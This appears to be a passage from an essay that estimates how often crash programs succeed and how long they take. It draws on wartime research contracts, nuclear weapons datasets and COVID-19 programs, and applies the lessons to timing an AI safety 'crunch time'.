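| Synthetic penicillin | Unknown structure and no suitable reagent | Small | Fermentation, which was already under way |
| HIV vaccine | No natural immunity to copy, and slow tests | Small by either deadline | Decades of basic research |
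| VaxGen's anthrax vaccine | Unstable product and payment only on delivery | Possibly large | Paying for development before ordering doses |
| ZMapp | Too few patients by the time doses were ready | Almost none by 2015 | Doses and a trial plan before the epidemic |

These four cases were picked because they failed, so they cannot show how common each cause of failure is. The table's judgments about what might have happened are also uncertain, and the causes overlap. VaxGen had a scientific problem as well as a bad contract. The search for synthetic penicillin lacked basic knowledge, but for the army the problem was that synthesis was the wrong technical route, and the solution was to put resources into fermentation instead. The government and the drug industry did that on a large scale. According to Swann's notes, thirteen companies built fermentation plants entirely at their own expense,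 and the government paid all or part of the cost of six more.

A sponsor can switch routes only if another one exists. HIV researchers had no alternative vaccine method that needed only larger factories. Alignment research is in the same position if, as Christiano's odds suggest, it has no proven method to scale up. In that case, penicillin synthesis and the HIV vaccine are better comparisons than the Manhattan Project, and both efforts went on far longer than the people in charge expected.

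## Records that count every project, including the failures

To learn how often crash programs fail, a forecaster needs a list compiled without regard to results. A contract register can work, because a clerk opens each file when the work begins. So can a list that historians compile later, if they include every case that began in a certain way, whatever its outcome. Records of roughly this kind exist for American military research in the Second World War, nuclear weapons programs and parts of the response to COVID-19. All have gaps, and in some the compilers let the outcome influence which cases they counted.

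### American war research

The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the wartime agency that Vannevar Bush ran, left a very full record. By mid-1946 it had spent more than $536 million on over 2,500 contracts, according to Gross and Sampat. Its weapons branch issued about 1,500 contracts and its medical branch 570. Roughly 100 more funded research on atomic fission before the Army took over that work.

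A project entered the record when the agency agreed to pay for it, sometimes within a week of reviewing the proposal. The record leaves out ideas the agency turned down, so it already reflects one round of selection, which removed some very weak candidates. Kline and Dexter (2016) report in *Secret Weapons, Forgotten Sacrifices* that at least six inventors offered the government a death ray between 1940 and 1943. Two of them claimed to have killed five ducks in flight, and an official suspected they had fed the birds strychnine-laced grain.

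The contracts are little help in determining what counted as success. The agency was buying research, so a contractor promised only to investigate a problem and submit a final report by a set date. By that standard, a contract succeeded even if the report concluded that the idea was useless. Contracts also ran for short periods, such as six months, on the informal understanding that the agency would extend them if the work went well. Anyone who treats each extension as a new case will therefore count promising projects several times and hopeless ones once.

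Nobody appears to have scored the contracts by whether they met their wartime purpose. Gross and Sampat (2025) came closest in *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War*, with data on all 590 medical contracts, including 17 with other government agencies. But they measured later outcomes: how many scientific papers appeared on the subjects the agency had funded, how many new drugs reached the market by 1975, and which topics entered two standard medical reference books. They describe the medical branch's wartime record only as mixed. The agency's totals of some 8,000 inventions and 3,000 patents don't give a success rate either, because a patent is counted whether or not anyone used the device.

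Some of the contracts would be hard to score as successes or failures. Kline and Dexter describe a system of ultraviolet beacons that let a pilot land at night without revealing the airfield. It worked in a flight test in August 1942, but the Army Air Forces decided they didn't need the extra secrecy. Another project, "Who, Me?", produced a foul-smelling liquid for use against the Japanese, and the sponsors shipped 500 tubes of each of two formulas in February 1945. The chemists had delivered what the sponsors asked for, but the liquid is unlikely to have affected the war.

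A third project, Fantasia, was a plan to frighten Japanese soldiers with a glowing balloon, perhaps in the shape of a demon or a fox. Its scientists were glad to be rid of it, and the minutes of a meeting in November 1943 describe it as "mercifully completed". A coder who searched the files for the word "completed" would wrongly count it as a success. Kline and Dexter picked many of their examples for being strange, so the article doesn't show how often ordinary projects failed.

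A program's result can differ greatly from the results of its projects. The medical branch's search for a malaria drug met its goal even though almost every candidate compound failed. After Japan cut off the supply of quinine, the standard treatment, researchers identified or synthesized more than 14,000 compounds in search of a substitute. The best new one, chloroquine, came too late for the war, but the military still got a malaria drug because researchers established that an existing compound, Atabrine, was safe and effective.

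The medical effort as a whole also seems to have helped solve the problem it was set up to solve, even though many of its contracts were disappointing. Gross and Sampat report that the ratio of deaths from disease to deaths from injuries among US servicemen fell from about 1 in the First World War to 0.07 in the Second. Research explains only part of that fall, since the influenza pandemic of 1918 had greatly increased deaths from disease in the earlier war.

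Much of what people know about OSRD comes from those who ran it or worked for it. In their earlier history of the agency, Gross and Sampat call such accounts the most direct evidence available but advise caution, because the writers may have had policy goals. Bush, for example, was campaigning for permanent government funding of basic research, so he had little reason to dwell on contracts that failed. A forecaster who wanted a success rate would therefore have to go back to the files.

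### Nuclear weapons programs

Political scientists have tried to list every state that sought nuclear weapons and to record whether it got them. In an influential 2004 dataset, Sonali Singh and Christopher Way placed each country, year by year, on a scale from no interest through exploration and pursuit to acquisition. A country counted as pursuing a weapon only if it took a concrete step, such as making a cabinet-level decision to build one or working on equipment that had no civilian use.

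Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes for “Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation”*, date the start of a program to the year the country's highest decision maker authorized it. For states that never declared a program, they use the year in which suspicious activity, such as building a plant to extract plutonium, noticeably increased. Nine of the 21 states they list, or 43 percent, acquired weapons. India, Yugoslavia and Iran each stopped and started again, so the list contains 24 separate attempts, of which about 38 percent produced weapons.

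These figures soon went out of date. Jo and Gartzke finished their notes in September 2006 and listed North Korea as still trying to build a nuclear weapon, but it tested a nuclear device the following month. Counting North Korea as a success raises the rate to 10 of 21 states, or 48 percent. Any list that includes unfinished programs will have this problem, and counting all of them as failures will make the success rate too low.

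In *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*, Bleek (2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored the possibility of a weapons program, 17 that launched one and ten that acquired deliverable weapons. The success rate is 32 percent if the denominator is every country that explored the idea, and 59 percent if it leaves out the 14 that never launched a program. Even the number of launches is uncertain, since another published summary of Bleek's paper gives 16.

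In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013), the political scientist Jacques Hymans counts 17 "dedicated" projects, meaning those that followed a clear commitment by a country's top leaders to produce a bomb. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, and they took about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three succeeded, and those took about 17 years. Iran is among the other seven, although its outcome was still open when he wrote.

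The later projects did worse, even though they could draw on published science and buy equipment on the black market. This suggests that knowledge wasn't the main obstacle. Hymans doesn't think money explains the decline either. Income per person at the start averaged $3,773 in the countries that succeeded and $5,520 in those that failed. He also doesn't attribute most of the decline to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because its inspections were weak until the early 1990s, and inspectors had missed a very large program in Iraq.

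He attributes the difference to management. In the early projects, scientists and engineers largely controlled their own work, even in the Soviet Union. In many of the later ones, political leaders overruled them on technical questions and favored loyalists. China fits this explanation better than it first appears to, because the general in charge, Nie Rongzhen, protected his experts from Mao's politics. China tested a bomb nine years after starting, three years ahead of its target.

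The case studies make this plausible, but much of the pattern could have a simpler cause. The countries best able to build a bomb mostly did so early, which left less capable ones to try later. Many programs also ended for political reasons. South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty after the United States promised to protect it, Taiwan stopped under foreign pressure, and Argentina and Brazil gave up their programs together in 1990. A failure rate that counts these programs doesn't measure how hard the engineering was.

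Hymans says his general pattern persists under other codings, and it does on Jo and Gartzke's dates, but it is much weaker. Six of the 12 attempts they date to before 1970 produced weapons, compared with four (including North Korea's) of the 12 since then. Hymans's list has a perfect early record only because it leaves out or redates several unsuccessful programs, including those of wartime Germany and Japan, and treats India's interrupted effort as one project. Germany is a doubtful entry in any case. Jo and Gartzke include it from 1941 because of an army patent, though the money and staff involved suggest the program never really started.

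Some failures are missing from these lists partly because they failed. Jo and Gartzke exclude Egypt on the grounds that it never acquired the large reactors it needed to make plutonium. They also exclude an Argentine project of the early 1950s, partly because it ended with the arrest of its leader, Ronald Richter. Richter, an Austrian physicist, had persuaded President Juan Perón to build him a fusion laboratory. Perón announced the supposed breakthrough to the world, but according to Hymans, Richter had badly misread his own experiment.

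There may be good reasons to leave out both cases. Nobody is sure, for example, that Richter was working on a weapon. But failing to get a reactor is an outcome, and dropping programs for that reason will raise the success rate. Jo and Gartzke's list also omits Libya, which bought a complete kit for a uranium enrichment plant in 1997 and gave up its program in 2003 with much of the equipment still in crates. A rival list by Ariel Levite includes Egypt, Libya and eight other states that Jo and Gartzke leave out. Adding all ten as unsuccessful cases would lower Jo and Gartzke's original rate from 43 percent to 29 percent.

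The nuclear records are too short to give a useful listing ratio. Popular lists of crash programs usually include the American bomb project and hardly ever any of the other 20. With one of the ten successes listed and none of the eleven failures, the ratio is infinite. If the lists had included one failure, it would have been about 1.

### How long the bomb programs took

Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, criticize research on nuclear proliferation because the start and completion dates of programs are ambiguous and scholars seldom check whether their findings hold under different dates. In India, for example, the prime minister authorized a nuclear explosive project in late 1964. His successor revoked the authorization in 1966 and approved a new project in 1972, though a group of scientists had carried on without official approval after the first was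 revoked. India exploded a device in 1974, but Jo and Gartzke count it as a nuclear power only from 1988, when it had components ready for quick assembly. India took 2, 10, 16 or 24 years, depending on which start and completion dates a researcher uses.

The table shows how quickly states succeeded. It uses Jo and Gartzke's dates and starts India's clock in 1972.

| Time since the program began | States with weapons | Share of 21 states |
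|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1 | 5% |
| 6 years | 3 | 14% |
| 8 years | 5 | 24% |
| 11 years | 7 | 33% |
| Up to September 2006 | 9 | 43% |

The United States is the only state in the three-year row. The dataset gives only calendar years, so each figure could be off by about a year, but no plausible correction would put a state in a nine-month row. The overall rate of 43 percent took decades to accumulate, which matters when someone quotes it in a discussion of a nine-month effort.

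The record includes one attempt to build a bomb in months. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq began what Hymans calls a "so-called 'crash program'" to make a single weapon from a small stock of highly enriched uranium that France and Russia had supplied in the 1970s. Iraq already had the uranium, the most difficult ingredient, as well as a large staff and a leader who wanted quick results, but the effort ran into technical problems and made almost no progress. Jo and Gartzke's dataset has one entry for Iraq, from 1973 to 2002, so counting entries misses this shorter failure.

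Most of the other entries aren't crash programs. Sweden's program, for example, lasted 23 years. Narang (2017), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, divides states' efforts to get the bomb into hedging, sprinting, hiding and sheltered pursuit, in which a powerful ally tolerates the work. Sprinters try to build a weapon as fast as they can, so they are the closest match to crash programs. A success rate for sprinters alone would be more relevant than the rate for all 21 states, but it would be based on only a few cases.

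### COVID-19 vaccines

Operation Warp Speed, the US government's vaccine program, began in May 2020. Officials said they had narrowed more than 100 candidate vaccines to 14, and they eventually made large development or purchase agreements for six. The six came from Moderna, AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson, Novavax, Pfizer with BioNTech, and Sanofi with GSK. Each joined the final portfolio after experts had judged it promising but before its main trial had produced results.

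Two of the six vaccines, from Pfizer and Moderna, had US authorization by the end of January 2021. Johnson & Johnson's followed in February 2021 and Novavax's in July 2022. The other two never received US authorization, though regulators elsewhere approved both. The portfolio's success rate is therefore two, four or six out of six, depending on the deadline and whose approval counts.

The success rate also depends on which candidates are counted. Pfizer paid for its own development and had a US contract to sell 100 million doses if the vaccine worked. Without Pfizer, one in five candidates met the deadline. If the 14 earlier candidates are counted instead, the rate is two in 14. Lists of the six finalists usually leave out a candidate that Merck dropped in January 2021 after weak early results, though the government had put about $38 million into it.

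In an early official description, the program promised 300 million doses by January 2021. In later versions, it promised 300 million doses, with the first available by January. The Government Accountability Office found that the companies had released 63.7 million doses by January 31, or 21 percent of 300 million. The program missed its original target but met the later January deadline for first doses, since vaccinations had begun in mid-December. Deliveries reached 300 million around the end of April.

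Whichever version a forecaster uses, this is the clearest case in these records of a program that came close to its goal within nine months. Two working vaccines reached the public about seven months after the official launch, though both drew on years of earlier research. The 33 percent rate is not a good guide to vaccine development in general, because experts had already discarded most of the candidates.

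### COVID-19 treatments

Drug research had a much worse record. PharmTech (2021) reported that Janet Woodcock, who directed Operation Warp Speed's work on treatments, said only 5 percent of more than 400 trials under way worldwide were "randomized and adequately powered". A trial is randomized if chance decides which patients receive the drug, and adequately powered if it has enough patients to detect a worthwhile benefit. Woodcock and her colleague Kevin Bugin also published a count of some 2,900 trial arms, the separate treatment groups within trials, and found that about 5 percent met the standard.

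The 5 percent measures whether a trial could give a usable answer, not whether the drug worked. Britain's RECOVERY trial produced both negative and positive results that were valuable. It showed that the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine didn't help hospital patients, and that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among those who needed oxygen. The dexamethasone result came about three months after the trial enrolled its first patient.

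Suppose a drug lowers the death rate from 25 percent to 20 percent. A trial needs about 2,200 patients to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. A trial with 140 patients has only about an 11 percent chance. Sixteen small trials would use about as many patients as the large one, and each would most likely show no clear effect. Researchers can sometimes combine the results of small trials, but only if the trials tested the same drug in similar patients and measured the same outcomes.

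Woodcock complained about the waste and duplication. The failures came largely from poor coordination, so more money for the same kind of research would have paid for more small trials. AI safety researchers could make the same mistake in crunch time if each team ran its own small experiment with different models and measures. They would have little time, so they would need to agree on shared tests beforehand.

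The 5 percent figure doesn't cover treatments that nobody tested, and a registered trial may never enroll anyone or publish its results. In February 2021, the COVID-evidence database listed 2,814 randomized trials, but only 283 trial publications had appeared. Some of the other trials were still running, so they were censored cases.

### Tests and ventilators

The US National Institutes of Health launched the Rapid Acceleration of Diagnostics program, RADx, in April 2020 to get more COVID-19 tests into use. By the end of July, its main technology program had received more than 600 complete applications, moved about 30 projects into a first phase of technical checks and chosen seven companies for manufacturing contracts. By October, 22 companies had such contracts. That is less than 4 percent of the applications, although most of the 22 had passed the first phase.

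A company can win a contract to expand production before it has a working test in use. Talis Biomedical, one of the first seven companies, didn't receive US authorization for its test until November 2021. Applicants were also self-selected, and the total includes ideas that had little chance from the start. The 4 percent therefore reflects how selective the program was more than how hard it is to invent a test. To estimate the success rate of well-funded projects, a forecaster would follow those that entered the first phase until they were either in use or abandoned.

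In March 2020 the British government feared that hospitals would run out of ventilators. It bought machines abroad and also set up the Ventilator Challenge, in which car makers, aerospace companies and others helped design and build them. The National Audit Office, which examines government spending, reported on the effort that September. The government had wanted 30,000 machines available by the end of June but didn't reach that number until early August. The Challenge cost about £277 million and supplied roughly 15,000 ventilators.

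The Challenge supported more than a dozen designs and dropped most of them. Most of the machines it delivered were a model that the medical company Penlon had adapted from its existing anesthesia equipment. New designs had to pass the same safety tests without an existing product to build on. The program did well at expanding production of equipment its engineers already understood, but much less well at bringing new designs into use within a few months.

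Demand was far lower than planners had feared, and hospitals didn't run out. Many of the new machines went into reserve. A forecaster could score the program as a near miss against its deadline, a success as insurance, or a failure to deliver before the first wave peaked in April. That failure may matter most for AI safety, because protection that arrives after the dangerous period has little value.

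### Why most projects can fail in a successful program

As with wartime penicillin, a program needs only enough of its projects to succeed. If each of n projects has a chance p of success, and their results are independent, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of six vaccine candidates has a one-in-three chance of success, the program has a 91 percent chance of at least one success. If the program needs two successes because a single company can't make enough doses, the chance falls to 65 percent. Both figures are far higher than the 33 percent for an individual candidate.

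The six Warp Speed vaccines were not independent, because they all targeted the same part of the virus, the spike protein. Suppose the spike had a two-in-three chance of being a good target and, if it was, each candidate had an independent one-in-two chance of working. Each candidate would still have had a one-in-three chance overall, but the program's chance of at least one success would have been 66 percent, instead of the 91 percent for six fully independent candidates. Twelve candidates would have raised it only to 67 percent. Once a portfolio has several projects that share an assumption, adding another raises the chance of success much less than adding one that could still work if the assumption were wrong.

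A program also has to recognize which projects worked. Vaccine trials with tens of thousands of volunteers could do that reliably, but alignment researchers may not have such a good test. If one of ten methods works, and a test passes a working method 90 percent of the time and a faulty one 20 percent of the time, then on average it will pass 0.9 working methods and 1.8 faulty ones. A method that passes therefore has only a one-in-three chance of working, and a developer who picks one of the approved methods will probably pick a faulty one.

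None of the records above gives a good program-level rate for crash programs in general. Operation Warp Speed, RADx and the Ventilator Challenge are each a single program, and OSRD's contracts have no scores. The nuclear lists include enough programs to calculate a rate, but most of those programs had years or decades to do their work.

| Record | Case | Success | Rate | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
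| OSRD | Contract | Never scored | None | Rejected ideas and wartime results |
| Nuclear programs, Jo and Gartzke | State with a program | Weapons by September 2006 | 9 of 21 (43%) | Unfinished programs and some failures |
| Nuclear programs, Bleek | State that explored a program | Deliverable weapons | 10 of 31 (32%) | Secret efforts |
| Nuclear programs, Bleek | State that launched a program | Deliverable weapons | 10 of 17 (59%) | Non-starts |
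| Nuclear programs before 1970, Hymans | Dedicated project | First test or usable weapon | 7 of 7 (100%) | Wartime Germany and Japan |
| Nuclear programs since 1970, Hymans | Dedicated project | First test or usable weapon | 3 of 10 (30%) | Final outcome in Iran |
| Operation Warp Speed | Finalist vaccine | US authorization by January 31, 2021 | 2 of 6 (33%) | Candidates rejected earlier |
| Operation Warp Speed | Whole program | 300 million doses by January 2021 | 21% of target | Only one program |
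| COVID-19 treatments | Trial | Able to give a usable answer | 5% | Trials that never finished |
| RADx | Application | Manufacturing contract by October 2020 | Under 4% | Whether the tests reached users |
| UK ventilators | Whole program | 30,000 available by the end of June 2020 | Missed by about five weeks | Only one program |

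## Deciding when a window starts and ends

A researcher can make India's bomb program last anywhere from 2 to 24 years by choosing different start and end dates, and the dates of most crash programs are almost as flexible. Each choice may be defensible. Estimates go wrong when someone uses a late start for the successes and an early one for the failures, or chooses dates after seeing which ones support their argument.

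A program's window can start with the discovery that makes the goal conceivable, the warning that makes it urgent, the decision to authorize the work, or full funding. It can end when somebody first demonstrates the result, when people use it at scale, when a deadline passes, or when the need disappears. Pairing each start with each end gives up to sixteen different lengths for the same program.

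### When the Manhattan Project began

The usual end point is the Trinity test of July 16, 1945, the first explosion of an atomic bomb. Most of the start dates below come from Atomic Archive's chronology *The Manhattan Project*.

| Possible start | Date | Months to Trinity |
|---|---|---|
| Hahn and Strassmann discover fission | December 1938 | 79 |
| Einstein's letter reaches Roosevelt | October 11, 1939 | 69 |
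| Officials announce an "all out" effort | December 6, 1941 | 43 |
| Roosevelt approves production of a bomb | January 19, 1942 | 42 |
| Roosevelt approves pilot plants and brings in the Army | June 17, 1942 | 37 |
| Groves takes charge | September 17, 1942 | 34 |
| Roosevelt approves $500 million | Late December 1942 | 31 |
| Bomb design begins at Los Alamos | April 1943 | 27 |

Even simple dates need checking. The chronology misprints the June 1942 approval as June 1943, which would shorten the window from 37 months to 25. The Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events* has the right year. The National Park Service says Roosevelt received Einstein's letter on August 2, 1939, the day Einstein wrote it. The economist Alexander Sachs actually had to wait more than two months to present it, and Roosevelt was noncommittal until a second meeting the next day (Gosling 2010, *The Manhattan Project*).

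Counting from the discovery of fission includes everything physicists had to learn, but for much of that time hardly anyone was trying to build a bomb. Counting from the warning to Roosevelt has the same drawback, since he first responded by setting up a small committee, which recommended buying some graphite and uranium oxide.

Authorization sounds more definite, but Roosevelt gave his approval several times. The Department of Energy describes the $500 million as following directly from his January 1942 commitments and logically from his tentative decisions in late 1939. Historians also disagree about when the effort became all-out. James Conant, Vannevar Bush's closest adviser on the bomb, announced an "all out" effort the day before the attack on Pearl Harbor, according to the official 1945 account, Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. Norris (2008),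 in *Lessons of the Manhattan Project*, thinks it became an "all-out crash program" only when Groves took over nine months later.

Norris's date fits the definition of a crash program better because Groves had the authority and the money to carry out the policy, whereas Conant was only announcing it. But the 34-month window leaves out the previous 45 months, when scientists discovered plutonium, compared ways of enriching uranium and concluded that a bomb was feasible. Anyone who quotes the 34 months should also mention this earlier work.

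Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, suggest a start that doesn't depend on officials. Their subject is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people at every kind of mental work. Their "runway" begins when researchers have made the main theoretical breakthroughs and understand the remaining problems well enough for a huge engineering effort to finish the job quickly. They think nuclear weapons had reached that point by 1942. In 1932, the US government could have spent 40 percent of the economy's output on nuclear physics and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew how to divide the problem into parts.

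A runway start would help show how quickly funding produces results once people know what to do, but people often learn only afterward whether they were on a runway. Levin and Maas give the example of the Strategic Computing Initiative, through which the US defense research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 in pursuit of something like general AI. DARPA had misjudged how ready the field was. A forecaster who starts the window only when a field is ready will find no window for this program and drop it, along with every other premature attempt, which leaves a sample made up mostly of successes.

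The Manhattan Project's path to a bomb looked less clear at the time than it does in hindsight. According to the Smyth Report, Conant thought in May 1942 that five ways of making bomb material were about equally likely to work. Hershberg writes in *Conant & the Bomb* that Conant recommended pursuing several at once out of despair at the lack of agreement.

### When it ended

Whether the window ends at the first test or the first use matters less for the atomic bomb than for most programs, because the bombing of Hiroshima came only three weeks after the first test. The National Park Service's official dates for the Manhattan Project, June 1942 to August 1947, give 62 months, but they include two years of running and then closing an organization that had already reached its goal.

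Deadlines are more troublesome, because whether the project met its deadline depends on which forecast is used. In March 1942 Bush told Roosevelt to expect completion in 1944. In May the heads of the research programs guessed that six bombs might be ready by July 1944, and possibly by January. The project failed by those forecasts. In July 1944 it had no bomb, and Los Alamos had just abandoned its design for a plutonium gun, which would have fired one piece of plutonium into another. But the National Academy's November 1941 estimate of three or four years was right, and so was Bush's prediction in August 1944 that a uranium bomb would almost certainly be ready by August 1, 1945, give or take a few days.

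Late forecasts tend to be accurate because there is little left to predict. A forecaster who uses each program's last deadline will therefore find that nearly all programs finished on time. Some deadlines aren't predictions. Groves said he always set completion dates he was sure his people could not meet, so that nobody would ease up. The fairest deadline to use is usually the one a program's leaders gave when they asked for funding.

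The need for a program can also disappear before anyone notices. Germany surrendered ten weeks before Trinity, and American fears of a German bomb had already faded in 1944, when an intelligence mission called Alsos found how little the Germans had achieved. The German program had foundered by mid-1942, according to notes published by Atomic Archive, so in hindsight the original need was gone before Groves took charge.

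Conant could not have known this. In May 1942 he thought the Germans might be as much as a year ahead and warned that "three months' delay might be fatal." A window that depends on a rival's progress ends, in practice, when the sponsors think it does. A forecaster judging how the program performed should use what its leaders believed at the time, and should treat whether the program turned out to be necessary as a separate question.

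### The first COVID-19 vaccine in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration authorized the first COVID-19 vaccine in the United States, made by Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech, on December 11, 2020. The choice of start date matters much more for the vaccine than for the bomb.

| Possible start | Date | Months to authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Karikó and Weissman publish a way to make messenger RNA less inflammatory | August 2005 | 184 |
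| Doctors report MERS, a related coronavirus disease | September 2012 | 99 |
| Researchers publish a stabilized coronavirus spike | August 2017 | 40 |
| Chinese scientists release the new virus's genome | January 10, 2020 | 11 |
| The government launches Operation Warp Speed | May 15, 2020 | 7 |
| Pfizer signs its US supply contract | July 22, 2020 | 5 |

The longest of these windows is nearly 40 times the shortest. The finished vaccine used both the 2005 and 2017 discoveries. It consists of messenger RNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. Early versions of the molecule caused too much inflammation to be useful, a problem the 2005 discovery addressed. The protein is the spike that coronaviruses use to enter cells. It changes shape easily, and the 2017 discovery, from research on MERS, was that two small substitutions hold it in the shape that antibodies need to recognize.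 Vaccine designers could apply that fix as soon as the new genome appeared.

The official program's seven months is therefore a poor estimate of how long it takes to invent a vaccine. The program's first successful vaccine came from the BioNTech and Pfizer candidates, which were already in human trials when Warp Speed launched. Volunteers had begun receiving them in Germany in April 2020 and in the United States in early May.

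The length of a window also depends on which event ends it. Pfizer announced that its vaccine worked on November 9, six months after the launch. Authorization came in the seventh month, and vaccine deliveries from all companies reached 300 million doses after eleven and a half months. An AI safety team might find a method that works within a few months and then take just as long to build it into every system that matters.

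### Why the programs on a list look fast

Dates can mislead even when everybody agrees on them, because lists of impressive projects tend to leave out the slow ones. Suppose crash programs take ten years on average, and a program's chance of finishing in the next month is the same however long it has been running (an exponential distribution). If people list only the programs that finish within three years, the list will include about 26 percent of all programs, and their average duration will be 1.4 years.

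If m is the true average and c is the cutoff, then

average of listed programs = m − c / (e^(c/m) − 1)

With m = 10 and c = 3, this is 10 − 8.57, or about 1.43 years. The table shows how the same three-year cutoff changes other averages.

| True average | Share finished within 3 years | Average of those listed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 78% | 1.14 years |
| 5 years | 45% | 1.35 years |
| 10 years | 26% | 1.43 years |
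| 20 years | 14% | 1.46 years |
| 100 years | 3% | 1.49 years |

The true average rises twentyfold between the second row and the last, but the listed average rises by less than two months. The listed average stays near half the cutoff, so it reflects what the compiler considered fast and gives almost no information about how long programs take. The share of programs that met the cutoff is far more informative, but calculating it requires a complete record. A forecaster who knew that 26 percent of all programs finished within three years could work back to the ten-year average.

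A real program's chance of finishing changes over time. Very few finish in the opening months, because someone has to build the factories or enroll the patients first. That would raise the average on the list somewhat, though never above three years.

A cutoff can also arise unintentionally. A list of successes compiled in 2026 can include a program that began in 2023 only if it succeeded within three years, so recent programs will look faster than old ones even if speeds haven't changed. Surveying the programs running on a given day makes programs look slower than they are, because long programs run on more days and are more likely to be included. With the same exponential durations and a steady flow of new programs, those in the survey would last 20 years on average from start to finish.

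### Programs that stopped early

When a sponsor abandons a program, the program has no completion time, so the forecaster has to decide how to handle it. Four cases are enough to show the problem.

| Program | Start | End | Months | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Warp Speed | Launch, May 15, 2020 | First vaccine authorized, December 11, 2020 | 7 | Success |
| German uranium program | Army takeover, September 1939 | Decision not to seek a bomb, June 1942 | 33 | Abandoned |
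| Manhattan Project | Groves's appointment, September 17, 1942 | Trinity, July 16, 1945 | 34 | Success |
| Apollo | Kennedy's speech to Congress, May 25, 1961 | Moon landing, July 20, 1969 | 98 | Success |

Germany's bomb program was probably a non-start, but treating it as abandoned is useful for showing how the method works.

One approach is to treat Germany as a censored case, which counts as evidence up to month 33 and then drops out. This is the Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use when patients leave a trial before it ends. At month 7, one of four programs succeeds, so three quarters remain unfinished. At month 33 Germany drops out. At month 34, one of the two programs still under observation succeeds, and half of the three quarters remain unfinished:

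3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8

The estimated chance of success by month 34 is therefore 5/8, or 62.5 percent. In effect, the method gives each program a quarter of the weight and, when Germany drops out, splits its weight equally between the two programs still running. Half of Germany's weight then counts as a success at month 34.

The alternative is to treat abandonment as a final outcome. Germany then stays in the count as a program that didn't deliver, so two of the four programs have succeeded by month 34 and the estimate is 50 percent.

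The 50 percent figure suits someone outside the program who wants to know how often a launched effort delivers by a given date. A program can fail to deliver because its sponsors lose patience. An AI company forecasting whether a rival's safety project will produce anything should count this way.

The 62.5 percent figure suits someone who wants to know how long the work would take if nobody gave up, for example because a company has committed to continuing. It assumes that abandoned programs were as promising as those that continued, so it is probably too high here, given the German army's reasons for stopping. The true share would be 75 percent if Germany would have succeeded in month 34, and 50 percent if it had no chance of succeeding by then. With only four cases, neither method can narrow that range much.

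A small change in dates can also change the result. If Germany's clock starts five months earlier, with the Berlin conference of April 1939, its program stops at month 38, after the American success at month 34. Three programs are then under observation when the American one succeeds, so the Kaplan-Meier estimate falls to 50 percent and the difference between the two methods disappears.

Both methods give 25 percent for a nine-month window, because only Warp Speed had finished by then and Germany hadn't yet stopped its program.

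### Cutting long programs into short ones

Hardly any large programs have lasted only a few months. A forecaster who needs more cases might cut the long ones into six-month slices and ask what each slice achieved. The Manhattan Project's 34 months make five full slices and one of four months. The events below are from Atomic Archive.

| Slice | Main events |
|---|---|
| September 1942 to March 1943 | Groves picks the three main sites, and Fermi's group achieves the first chain reaction |
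| March to September 1943 | Bomb design begins, and Oppenheimer reports that a bomb may need three times as much material as expected |
| September 1943 to March 1944 | A pilot reactor makes plutonium, but the first two uranium separation units at Oak Ridge develop faults |
| March to September 1944 | Los Alamos abandons the plutonium gun and reorganizes around implosion |
| September 1944 to March 1945 | Hanford's first reactor starts up, and Los Alamos receives its first plutonium |
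| March to July 1945 | Los Alamos tests a plutonium bomb |

A window covering only part of a program can show how fast a well-staffed program responds to a setback. When the plutonium gun proved unworkable, the scientists turned to implosion, which squeezes plutonium with explosives from all sides, and tested a working bomb twelve months later. The project at that stage was more like an AI laboratory with researchers and computers already in place than it was in its first year. Even though the scientists had already worked on implosion in 1943, they needed more than nine months.

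Choosing a window because it ended in success is selection on the outcome again, this time within a single program. The world's first chain reaction came 76 days after Groves took over, but Fermi had been working toward one since 1939. A window covering the six months from March 1944 would give a very different impression of the same program.

Longer programs offer more chances to pick an impressive window. Suppose each six-month slice has a 20 percent chance of containing an impressive achievement. A program with six slices has a 74 percent chance of at least one such slice, and a program the length of Apollo, with 16 full slices, has a 97 percent chance. The Apollo 8 entry on Collison's list covers one of these slices.

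A forecaster who uses slices should use all of them. The four programs above divide into 31 slices, counting incomplete ones, and contain three final successes, so a slice has about a 10 percent chance of ending the program successfully. This figure is crude because more than half of the slices come from Apollo and a first slice has a smaller chance than a late one. The slices of one program also aren't independent, because each starts with whatever the last one left behind.

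Overlapping work also makes it hard to choose where a window ends. Norris notes that the Manhattan Project carried out research, development and construction at the same time. In one plant, workers had nearly finished installing machinery when Groves decided on a different design and had it all stripped out. An analyst who ended the window just before his decision would count that machinery as progress.

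If only part of a program's history is relevant, the forecaster should choose that window by the event that starts it, before looking at how it ended. Reasonable choices include "the first six months after full funding" and "the six months after the main plan failed." The forecaster should then apply the same rule to every program in the set, including those that collapsed.

### Where an AI safety window might begin and end

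AI developers have no agreed date for the start of crunch time. One proposal comes from an alignment roadmap published in 2026 with AI 2040, a set of scenarios from the group that wrote the forecast AI 2027. The roadmap is a self-described rough draft, so its boundaries are tentative. It mainly concerns a scenario in which the leading company uses up its lead over competitors on safety, which *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, in the newsletter thezvi, calls "Burn the Lead". The roadmap assumes that a rival would overtake the company within 1 to 12 months, a slightly wider range than the 2 to 9 months in Greenblatt's earlier plan C.

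| Boundary | What marks it | Nearest historical equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive safety work begins | AI speeds up the labor in AI research about threefold, or can do nearly all of a fairly senior research engineer's job | Warning or first authorization |
| Pause begins | AI is capable enough to run AI research and continuing safety work, if people could trust it | Full commitment of resources |
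| Handoff | The company lets AIs manage the development of their successors and make strategic decisions | Use at scale |
| Outer limit | A rival catches up | Deadline |

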